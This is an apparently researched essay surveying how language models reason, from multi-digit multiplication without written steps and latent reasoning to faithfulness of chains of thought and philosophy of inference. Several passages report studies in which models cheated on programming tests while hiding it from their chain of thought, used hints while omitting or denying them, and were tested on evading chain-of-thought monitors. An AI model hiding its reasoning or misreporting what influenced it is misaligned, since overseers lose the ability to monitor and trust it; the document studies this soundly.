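The digits already written help only a little. The 0 in the tens place doesn't show whether that column added up to 0, 10 or 20, so the network has to keep the carry in its hidden states or calculate it again. In the product of two nine-digit numbers, the ninth digit from the right depends on 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 products of single digits and the carries from eight earlier columns.

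GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 117 million weights, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out its steps, with 99 percent accuracy. It was 11 times as fast as the version that wrote out its steps in about 246 tokens per problem. The same network trained only on questions and answers got none of the nine-digit problems right and only 29 percent of the four-digit ones. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) presents an earlier method, which trained a model to imitate the hidden states of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. That model could solve four-digit problems but got only 10 percent of five-digit ones right.

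The network can't have memorised the products, because there are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers and the training set had only 808,000 problems. It must have learned some way of calculating, though not necessarily the one it had previously written out. Since multiplication is in TC0, a network can in principle do much of the work in parallel.

Removing the steps twice as fast made the results worse, as did removing them from the end instead of the beginning. With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could no longer learn to drop all the steps, but a version that still wrote some of them got over 70 percent right at four times the usual speed.

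Deng and colleagues also tested gradual removal on the grade-school mathematics problems on which distillation had failed. Mistral 7B, which has a tenth as many weights as Llama-2-70B, got 51 percent right without writing any steps, so a model can do better in one pass than the 7 percent from the distillation experiment. Most of the improvement probably came from the much larger training set of 378,000 problems, because Mistral reached 38 percent when trained on these problems without any steps. Gradual removal added 13 points, but writing out the steps still did better, at 68 percent. For another model, Phi-3, gradual removal raised the score only from 28 to 31 percent, while writing out the steps raised it to 74.

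The 2023 paper compares unwritten reasoning to how people leap to a conclusion once they have thoroughly internalised a concept. But the people in the 1977 letter searches kept doing the whole task and stopped rehearsing without anyone removing any steps.

### Passing on hidden states instead of words

A language model can also keep its intermediate steps without putting them into words. When it picks a token, it loses most of the information in its last hidden state, which may have favoured several continuations. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method developed at Meta that feeds the hidden state itself back in as the next input. The model makes several of these passes before it returns to words, and each pass can build on the one before, as written steps can.

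The trainers borrow the idea of removing written steps gradually. At each stage, they replace another written step with one or more of these hidden steps. They train the hidden steps only to help the model predict the remaining text, not to encode the sentences they replaced, so the model may learn to represent a step differently from how a person would write it.

Hao and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on logic puzzles they invented. Each puzzle is a set of linked statements such as "every A is a B", and the model has to find which of two conclusions follows, in up to six steps. A model that wrote out its reasoning often started down a wrong path and then invented a link. Coconut did better, and its accuracy rose as more of the steps were hidden. To see what it was doing, the researchers made it switch to words partway through. They concluded that an early hidden step can represent several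 possible next steps at once, and that the model drops the bad ones as it goes, somewhat like a program searching all branches of a tree level by level, although nobody trained it to do this. The evidence comes from a small model and artificial puzzles, and the fact that a hidden state can be turned into several different words doesn't necessarily mean the model is comparing them.

Later methods give the hidden steps more guidance. *SIM-CoT* (2025) compares methods by what they train on. Coconut learns from the text that follows the hidden steps, mainly the answer. CODI also pushes the hidden states at certain points towards those of a teacher that writes its steps. SIM-CoT supervises each hidden step separately, which makes training more stable. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the causal structure of the hidden steps in Coconut and CODI, using models with up to 4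 billion weights, which are still small compared with commercial systems.

A recurrent-depth model can run a block of its layers repeatedly on the block's own output before producing a token, and it doesn't need examples of written reasoning. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one and found that its reasoning improved greatly when it ran the block more times. The model, which they call a proof of concept, had 3.5 billion weights and could use up to 50 loops per token, which according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) took about as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights. Each loop adds delay and, in standard implementations, needs its own stored data, so a model with many loops may not fit on a phone.

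Neither approach escapes the fixed-depth limit if the number of passes is fixed. Hao and colleagues gave Coconut the same number of hidden steps for every question, and He and colleagues point out that such a model has the same kind of limit as one that answers immediately, though the limit is higher in practice. A model can get past it only if the number of hidden steps grows with the problem. Recurrent-depth models at least make this easy, because users can increase the number of loops.

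### What current models solve without writing

Most commercial models have not been specially trained to drop their written steps, but they still solve a fair number of problems without them. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave several models 907 mostly easy problems from school mathematics competitions and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, got 45 percent right. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it got about 91 percent.

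He also used Opus 4.5 to make rough estimates of how long the problems would take a good secondary-school competitor. Opus 4.5 correctly solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may well do better.

Meaningless text also helped. When Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45 to 51 percent. A row of dots or a passage of dummy Latin did about as well, and so did repeating the problem five times. A reader suggested that the gain might come from the prompt, which promised "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt then told the model that the numbers were there to make it forget, and the gain stayed the same.

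Extra tokens give the network more places to calculate, since each token has its own hidden state at every layer, but they don't make the network any deeper. He et al. argue that filler can therefore help only with work that a network can do in parallel. That fits Greenblatt's result if the gain comes from arithmetic, which he thinks is possible but hasn't shown. Older models needed special training to benefit from filler, and the first Claude model in his tests to gain from the extra text was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

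He and colleagues measured something similar in open reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before answering. They let each model finish its reasoning, replaced the reasoning with filler and asked for the answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, four models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights still got between 13 and 33 percent right, and the largest did best. But the share of problems that needed the written steps hardly changed with size, staying between 52 and 60 percent.

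Some companies now sell models that never write steps. He and colleagues mention Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 as a "System One" model. It makes a single pass and returns a probability for every possible answer. It is meant for jobs such as sorting messages or passing a request to the right department, where a chain of thought would probably waste time.

### Stored answers and unseen steps

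A model that immediately answers 45 percent of competition problems correctly might have calculated the answers or seen them before. Greenblatt had first tried better-known problems, including past papers from the AIME, an American competition. Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 percent of them right without writing anything, and it did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. He took this as strong evidence that the model had memorised the answers, so he dropped those problems. On the problems he kept, accuracy fell as the problems got harder.

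The alphabet arithmetic experiments relied on the same reasoning, but the psychologists could measure how long people took. A forward pass takes the same time for any problem, so researchers have to look at language models' errors instead. Greenblatt also rejected the MATH collection, from which MATH-500 comes. He and colleagues interpret the 13 to 33 percent as problems that the models can solve without step-by-step work, but the models could be recalling some of the answers.

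Longer problems can also expose a shortcut. He and colleagues trained networks on another puzzle with 60 possible answers, in which part of the answer depends only on how often each move occurs and the rest depends on the order. With 128 moves, the networks that wrote no steps got a quarter of the answers right. A network would get the same score if it counted the moves, narrowed the 60 possibilities to 4 and guessed. A constant-depth method for the whole puzzle exists, but training didn't find it. If the researchers had checked only whether the networks beat chance, they might have concluded that the networks could follow the moves.

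For questions about facts, researchers have to make sure that the question and answer never appeared together in the model's training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out the year, 1984, and then the host. It could also answer "the United States" because her name and that country often appear in the same texts. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

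*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) goes further and teaches models invented facts. For example, a model might learn that a made-up person was born in Lisbon, then have to name the river that runs through that person's birthplace without writing any steps. No text could have contained the answer, so a model that gets it right must have combined the two facts. Models including GPT-4o could do this when one fact was invented and the other was real, but they failed when both were invented. So models sometimes take unwritten steps, but this depends on how they learned the facts. A person who had learned both facts would find the second version no harder.

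These tests show that a model is doing more than recalling an answer, but not what else it is doing. To find that out, researchers have to change an intermediate value inside the network, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network and Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. In the multiplication example, researchers could look for where the network stores the carried 1 and change it to a 2. If the network uses the carry, it should write 508 instead of 408. A network that had stored the whole product would have no carry to change. But finding no carry wouldn't prove that the network had memorised the answer, because it might calculate without carrying.

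Models that have dropped their written steps do worst on access. They can use an intermediate result, but it doesn't appear in their output, and they may be unable to report it. An ordinary one-pass model also hardly meets the cost criterion, while a recurrent-depth model meets it about as well as the Sokoban agent, because it does better with more time. Their flexibility depends on their training. GPT-2 Small learned only one kind of sum, whereas Opus 4.5 can follow a new instruction immediately. None of these experiments tests agency.

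## Language models that write out reasoning before they answer

Researchers disagree about which kind of human thinking an ordinary language model resembles. Sun, who designed CLARION, groups language models with intuition. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls the same models "quintessential System 2 machines". Sun and Roitman are looking at different features of the models, and don't disagree about any experiment or about how a transformer works.

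Sun compares the known features of human intuition with those of language models and finds that most match. Both are associative, exploit statistical patterns and depend on a great deal of repeated experience. Neither has step-by-step executive control that directs each inference according to its content. He also cites experiments in which models made human-like errors, such as reasoning less accurately when the logical conclusion was not believable. He finds that models lack, among other things, the ability to monitor their own thinking and to change course without retraining, so his argument depends mainly on flexibility and something close to agency.

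Roitman relies on the computation and time that written reasoning takes. A model that writes a hundred tokens has to make a hundred forward passes, one after another. By his estimate, this typically takes between half a second and five seconds for a simple decision, which a specialised one-pass model can make in 10 to 70 milliseconds. He uses the label only as an analogy for how a system computes and does not claim that it thinks as people do.

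Working one token at a time is weak evidence of deliberation, though. An adult reciting the alphabet also produces one item after another, with hardly any thought. A model could likewise settle on "ten cents" in its first few tokens and use the next hundred to justify it. Those later tokens would not be steps towards the answer, because the answer would not depend on them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *From System 1 to System 2*, class plain models such as GPT-4o as System 1 (automatic) and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as System 2 (deliberate). Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, draw this distinction within a single model. They consider the choice of each next word automatic, but the model rereads everything it has written, so its text can serve as an external short-term memory, as a notepad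 does for a person.

| Source | What counts as System 1 | What counts as System 2 | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Language models | Separate symbolic processes | Flexibility, control |
| Roitman | Models that decide in one pass | Models that write token by token | Cost |
| Li and colleagues | Plain language models | Reasoning models | Cost |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | Choosing the next word | Using the written text as a memory | Access |

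The notepad view fits an idea drawn from Soar, that deliberation may consist of automatic steps connected by a memory. It is also the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can change the notepad's contents and see whether the answer changes.

### How training produces long reasoning

Reasoning models learn to write at length through reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in January 2025, when it released R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, got no examples of long reasoning to imitate. It wrote a group of attempts at each question, and a program rewarded those that ended in the correct answer. (It also rewarded attempts for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, which the example below ignores.) Training then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

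advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one attempt out of four is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

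R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though it was never instructed to reason for longer. Attempts that tried a second approach or checked a result were right more often, so training favoured them. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 percent, according to DeepSeek's first published figures.

Li and colleagues report that o1 and its successor o3 use phrases such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively" when they check their work. Sometimes the model then finds a mistake. But the phrase alone is weak evidence that a model is checking its work, since the designers of another model, Marco-o1, inserted "Wait! Maybe I made some mistakes! I need to rethink from scratch" themselves while generating long reasoning.

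The reward in R1-Zero's training depends on the final answer, so a chain of thought with a false step gets the same reward as a sound one if the answer is right. An honest account of how the model reached a wrong answer gets no reward. Some developers use process reward models, which score each step for correctness but can't detect whether the model relied on it. Training on the text can also backfire. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on programming tests. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

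Users can usually choose how much a reasoning model writes. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes settings that range from none to high. With an open model, a researcher can also force an answer by stopping the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and inserting the marker that ends it. People mostly start deliberating without being told to, for instance when two intuitions conflict. Some commercial systems now partly automate the choice of when to reason at length. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose which questions to send to the version that does so.

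### Trick questions with and without written steps

Hagendorff and colleagues began their work with GPT-3 and later added ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote 150 new problems of the bat-and-ball and lily-pad kind, since models had probably seen the originals. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs a dollar more. They added 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. About 450 people answered a sample of the same items. These are the percentages of correct answers, and of the tempting wrong answer on the reflection problems:

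| | Reflection problems, correct | Reflection problems, tempting answer | False-assumption questions, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 26 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 18 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 88 |

The two chat models wrote out steps for most of the reflection problems, which resembles the textbook account of deliberation correcting intuition, but they did almost as well when Hagendorff and colleagues told them to give the shortest possible answer without explaining. GPT-4 fell only from 95 to 88 percent correct, and ChatGPT-3.5 didn't change significantly. When told to use algebra, GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 29 percent of the time instead of 80, but mostly because it now made other mistakes, and it got 28 percent right.

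Solved examples helped GPT-3 more than algebra did. After seven solved lily-pad problems, its score on new ones rose from 12 to 92 percent without any written steps. It only had to learn to subtract one from the total. The reflection test has the same problem with people, because some of them know the trick.

Hagendorff and colleagues infer that GPT-3's quick answers must have come from a System-1-like process, because they assume the network has no mechanism for anything else. That assumption was reasonable then, but it looks weaker now that researchers have found look-ahead within a single forward pass of a chess network.

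### Is slower better?

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained models to prefer one style of answer over another. They collected 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer that followed a mental shortcut and a careful answer that avoided it. Asked whether a diet works, for example, the intuitive answer points to the celebrities who follow it. GPT-4o wrote most of the material, an expert revised about a fifth of the answers, and the two sets had almost the same average length. The researchers then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to prefer the intuitive answers and another to prefer the careful ones. These are the percentages of correct answers on some standard tests, for one of the two training methods they used:

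| Test | Original model | Intuitive style | Careful style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

The arithmetic results are clear, but the common-sense results are much less so. The intuitive style gained 1.4 points on CSQA, or about 17 more correct answers out of 1,221. The largest common-sense difference is the careful model's loss on StrategyQA, which almost disappeared with the other training method. Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on mixtures of the two styles and found that accuracy changed smoothly from one end to the other, which would be odd if they had been switching between two separate systems. But their training changed how the model writes, and every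 version still makes one pass per token. The intuitive model commits to an answer sooner and hedges less, which resembles a person's confident manner more than an automatic process.

Longer reasoning can also accompany worse results. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. On ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, the reasoning models outscored the plain models they were paired with. On ToMATO, which uses conversations, they scored lower in every comparison. Results were mixed on HiToM, which has questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest.

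Gong and colleagues conclude that too much deliberation harms social reasoning, but their limit on output length could also explain the results. Where they could, they limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens, which is very roughly 8,000 characters of English. R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. If the limit also applied to reasoning, R1 may have reached it before answering in many of these cases. That would also explain why the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved from 0.481 to 0.706 when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Hard questions also produce both long responses and errors, so the correlation between the two is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors.

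Other results are harder to explain by lack of space. Removing the multiple-choice options markedly improved the reasoning models' scores. Gong and colleagues found that, with options present, the models tended to look for the most plausible one instead of working through the story. Asking plain models to reason briefly also helped, raising DeepSeek-V3's score on HiToM from 0.665 to 0.723. On the hardest questions, the reasoning and plain versions of Qwen3-32B both got 58 right, the reasoning version alone got another 49, and the plain version alone got another 39. More writing seems to change which problems a model can solve, as well as how many.

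The shopping experiment by Halimeh and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They had six current models act as agents in a simulated online grocery, choosing between products in six categories. In some runs the shop preselected one product, and in others it labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Theorists of nudging call a default an automatic nudge, because it works on people who don't stop to think, and a social label a reflective one, because it gives people something to think about. In *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers ran a similar experiment on three models that choose in one pass, including Jev. The table shows how often each kind of agent took the promoted product.

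| Agent | Preselected product | Product with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, low-reasoning setting | 92% | 96% |
| Language model, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
| One-pass decision models | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

Without any nudge, the decision models chose the product in 47 to 49 percent of cases, close to chance. Kaltenpoth and colleagues see a System 1 pattern in them, since the default moved them more than the label did. But the language models responded slightly more to the label even at the low setting, so a lack of written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The tasks also differed slightly between the two experiments. Following the label may also be reasonable, because a shopper with no other information has some reason to buy what other customers like, whereas a ticked box gives no reason to buy. On that reading, reasoning made the agents a little more responsive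 to reasons, though they still accepted the default 86 percent of the time.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known argument that reasoning models don't really reason. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

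Plain models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disk tower almost perfectly but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, which suggests that it was relying on familiarity with the tower.

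A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it partly as a joke, with Claude as co-author, and later acknowledged mistakes in it. But one of its objections was decisive. Apple had marked models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve, since six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three.

Another explanation in the reply was the limit on output. Assuming ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens available would hold about 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not 13. So the limit can explain failures on the largest towers, but the models were already failing on smaller ones.

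Occasional mistakes could explain more of the collapse. A single wrong move spoils the solution, so even a model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, would fail more often as solutions get longer.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Accuracy on the whole puzzle drops sharply as the number of moves grows, even though the model is equally likely to get each move right. A person writing out a thousand moves would probably make a mistake too. Accumulated errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

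Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings, and models then solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble with the tower at around eight disks, even when they could produce the solution in stages. Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They gave the strategy to a small non-reasoning language model, ran it separately for each move, and had several copies vote on it.

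So a plain model can carry out the individual steps, and an outside program can connect them. The 2025 reasoning models did badly at keeping a very long procedure going by themselves. That is a weakness in a deliberate thinker, but people have it too, and they also use paper or a computer to help. The result doesn't show that the shorter reasoning was an illusion.

### Does the writing produce the answer?

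The Apple experiments looked at how well models reason. Another worry is that the written steps may have little to do with the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option, or an answer hidden in the question's formatting data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent.

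The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, and often gave a roundabout justification for the hinted option. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers at first raised the rate at which models mentioned the hint, but the rate levelled off below 30 percent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for picking wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so on more than 99 percent of questions, and in five of the six versions of the experiment they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time.

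These rates vary widely with the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study by Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A model may thus comment on a hint when something is wrong with it, but use one that works without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning ones, though it used only one kind of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a worse problem than omission, in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question when their answers showed that they had used one.

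A model can leave out a hint and still depend on everything else it wrote, so researchers have also tested that dependence by altering the reasoning itself. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic shortened Claude's chains of thought, reworded them and inserted mistakes into them. If a model gives the same answer despite a mistake inserted into its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend much on that reasoning. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Larger models tended to depend on the steps less, presumably because they could already answer without them.

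In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing a record of a search through the maze. They trained others on records that belonged to different mazes. This second group learned to write steps unrelated to the problem, yet found the route about as often as the first, and more often on some unfamiliar mazes. The steps may have helped only as filler does, and would have misled anyone who read them as an explanation.

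Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) trained a large language model on long written solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Using only solutions that ended in the wrong answer lowered the model's accuracy by 3.2 percent, but shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. So a model can learn to reason from examples that contain mistakes, as long as each step still follows from the one before.

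### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also compare an explanation with what happens inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers at once. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is about 92, while the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The two results are then combined to give 95.

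When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the network had used a different one. Claude learned to add by being trained to predict the right token and learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method.

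This failure differs from the one in the hint experiments. Claude wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have produced the answer. If Claude had written the carrying steps first, it could have used each step in the next, and the explanation might well have been true.

But steps written in advance can be false too. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that someone had got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate such a cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then that 5 × 0.8 = 4. Inside the network, the researchers could see it start from the suggested 4 and work backwards to the 0.8 it needed. (The cosine is really about 0.755, so the answer should have been 3.) When they asked for the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the model did calculate 0.8 and went on from there, but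 its written answer was almost identical to the first.

### When a model can't do without its steps

Most of these failures come from problems where the model had an easier way to reach the answer. A hint such as "the professor thinks it's A" takes no working out, so the model can use it in a single pass, regardless of what it writes. A 2025 paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, centres on the distinction between written reasoning that rationalises an answer and written reasoning that computes it. In the second case the model has to write out its intermediate results, and hiding them makes it less accurate. The researchers found that models could learn to get such reasoning past a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed human advice or training aimed at that goal.

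In August 2025, the research organisation METR ran a version of the hint experiments with harder hints, which a model could use only by carrying out a calculation. When a model used one of these hints, its chain of thought nearly always showed the calculation. The models didn't always admit that they were relying on a hint, but a reader could tell from the working that they were.

Written steps can do plenty of this kind of work, as the die puzzle and the competition problems showed. Longer reasoning may also be easier to check. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that models with higher effort settings generally gave a monitor more useful information. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that chains that omitted the hint were longer, because the two results measure different things. A long chain can show most of what a model did and still leave out one influence, such as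 the hint.

As models get better, they can do more in a single pass, so their written reasoning has to be informative only on increasingly hard problems. This creates a trade-off between how capable a model is and how far readers can rely on what it writes. Faithfulness depends on the problem as much as on the model, so a single percentage for all of a model's reasoning doesn't mean much.

### People invent explanations too

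People don't always know why they did something, so it would be unfair to hold these models to that standard. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty percent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position had influenced the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

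Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying common theories about why people act. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation guessed the same reasons the participants gave. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this well, because it describes how people generally add, and anyone could have given it without watching Claude.

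In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used a conjuring trick to swap in the other picture. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to earrings or a smile that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

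People do the same with logic. Roitman recounts one of the closest human matches for the cosine example, a card puzzle that Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans studied in the 1970s. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the participant has to say which cards could show that a rule is false. For the rule "if there is a B, there is a 3", most people pick the B and the 3, although turning over the 3 can't refute it. For the rule "if there is a B, there is not a 3", they pick the same two cards, and this time they are right. They seem to just choose the cards named in the rule. But those who got the second version right said they were looking for a card that would break the rule, a principle they hadn't applied to the first. Wason and Evans concluded that the explanations were often rationalisations.

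But in the experiments with stockings and faces, people explained a choice they had already made and had barely needed reasons for. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are much more reliable when they think aloud during a task, because they are then reporting what is in working memory. Someone multiplying 38 by 7 aloud says "210" and "56" before "266", and if they had said "46" instead of "56", they would have got a different answer. The way people are questioned also matters. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013 and helped some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. These participants detected 80 percent of the swaps, compared with 33 percent for the others.

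Claude's explanation of its addition is therefore best compared with the shopper's explanation of choosing stockings, and a chain of thought on a hard problem with a person multiplying aloud. In each pair, the human and the model do about equally well or badly, for similar reasons. One difference is that a model can be trained to produce convincing reasoning by rewarding only its final answers, thousands of times over, which would be hard to do with a person. Another is that an experimenter can edit a model's written reasoning and see what follows, which nobody can do with the thoughts in a person's head. This is possible because the model carries nothing from one token to the next except the text and what it computed while processing it.

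A reasoning model clearly meets the cost criterion on hard problems, since it takes serial steps and does better with more of them, up to a point. It is flexible because it can take up a new instruction or a corrected fact and reason from it at once. It can access and reuse what it has written, but it doesn't have reliable access to what else influenced its answer. The evidence on agency is mixed. Results on harder problems show that the reasons a model writes down sometimes led to its answer, but the hint experiments show that this isn't always so.

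## What it takes to say that a machine reasons

The evidence on agency is mixed partly because there is no agreement on what would count as evidence. Philosophers have developed accounts of what it takes to do something for a reason, mostly with people in mind, and these accounts lead to different conclusions about machines.

Suppose someone asks a language model to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. The model writes that an odd number has the form 2k + 1, where k is a whole number, so the sum is

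(2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1)

which is even. Then it writes that this is a mistake, because using k for both numbers covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5. It tries again with a second letter:

(2k + 1) + (2m + 1) = 2(k + m + 1)

This proof reaches the same conclusion as before, but now the argument is sound. A person who did this would clearly have reasoned. It is harder to say whether the model did, because this is a standard exercise with a common mistake, and the training texts may have contained both.

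### What a person does and what a brain does

In his 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*, Daniel Dennett distinguished two levels of explanation. Saying that a woman pulled her hand off a stove because it hurt is an explanation at the personal level, since it is about her and her pain. An account of the nerve signals involved is at the sub-personal level. It explains how her arm moved, but none of the nerves is in pain or wants to get away from the stove.

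Rupert's *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* lists what philosophers have since placed at the personal level, including consciousness, beliefs that a person can offer as reasons, a certain consistency among those beliefs, and responsibility for one's actions. In his example, Sarah goes to the kitchen because she wants a sandwich and believes she can make one there.

A person's brain can carry out an inference without the person inferring anything. The brain has to work out the shape of a table from flat images on the retina, which psychologists since Hermann von Helmholtz have called unconscious inference. But someone who sees a table doesn't conclude that it is there. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager apply the same point to machines in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026). A model could have an ability that depends on inference without itself making inferences. So finding look-ahead inside a chess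 network can't settle whether the whole system reasons.

### Taking one thing to support another

Paul Boghossian asks what separates inferring from just having one thought after another. He imagines a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then always thinks of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, and does so because of what the first is about, but the man hasn't concluded anything. Boghossian's answer, published in 2014, is the taking condition, which requires a thinker who infers to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that.

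Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, starts with why we want the idea of inference. When someone infers that the streets are wet from the fact that it rained, the rain becomes their reason for the belief. We can then ask whether it is a good reason and hold them responsible for reasoning well or badly. He contrasts this with digestion, which can also go well or badly but nobody controls directly. For him, inferring has to be something the thinker does and could have done differently.

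When people infer from rain that the streets must be wet, most don't stop to think about whether the rain supports that conclusion. Boghossian replies that they tacitly take the rain to support it. He compares this to unlocking a phone, where people first learn the steps explicitly and later follow them while thinking about other things. If the phone doesn't respond, they try to recall the rule.

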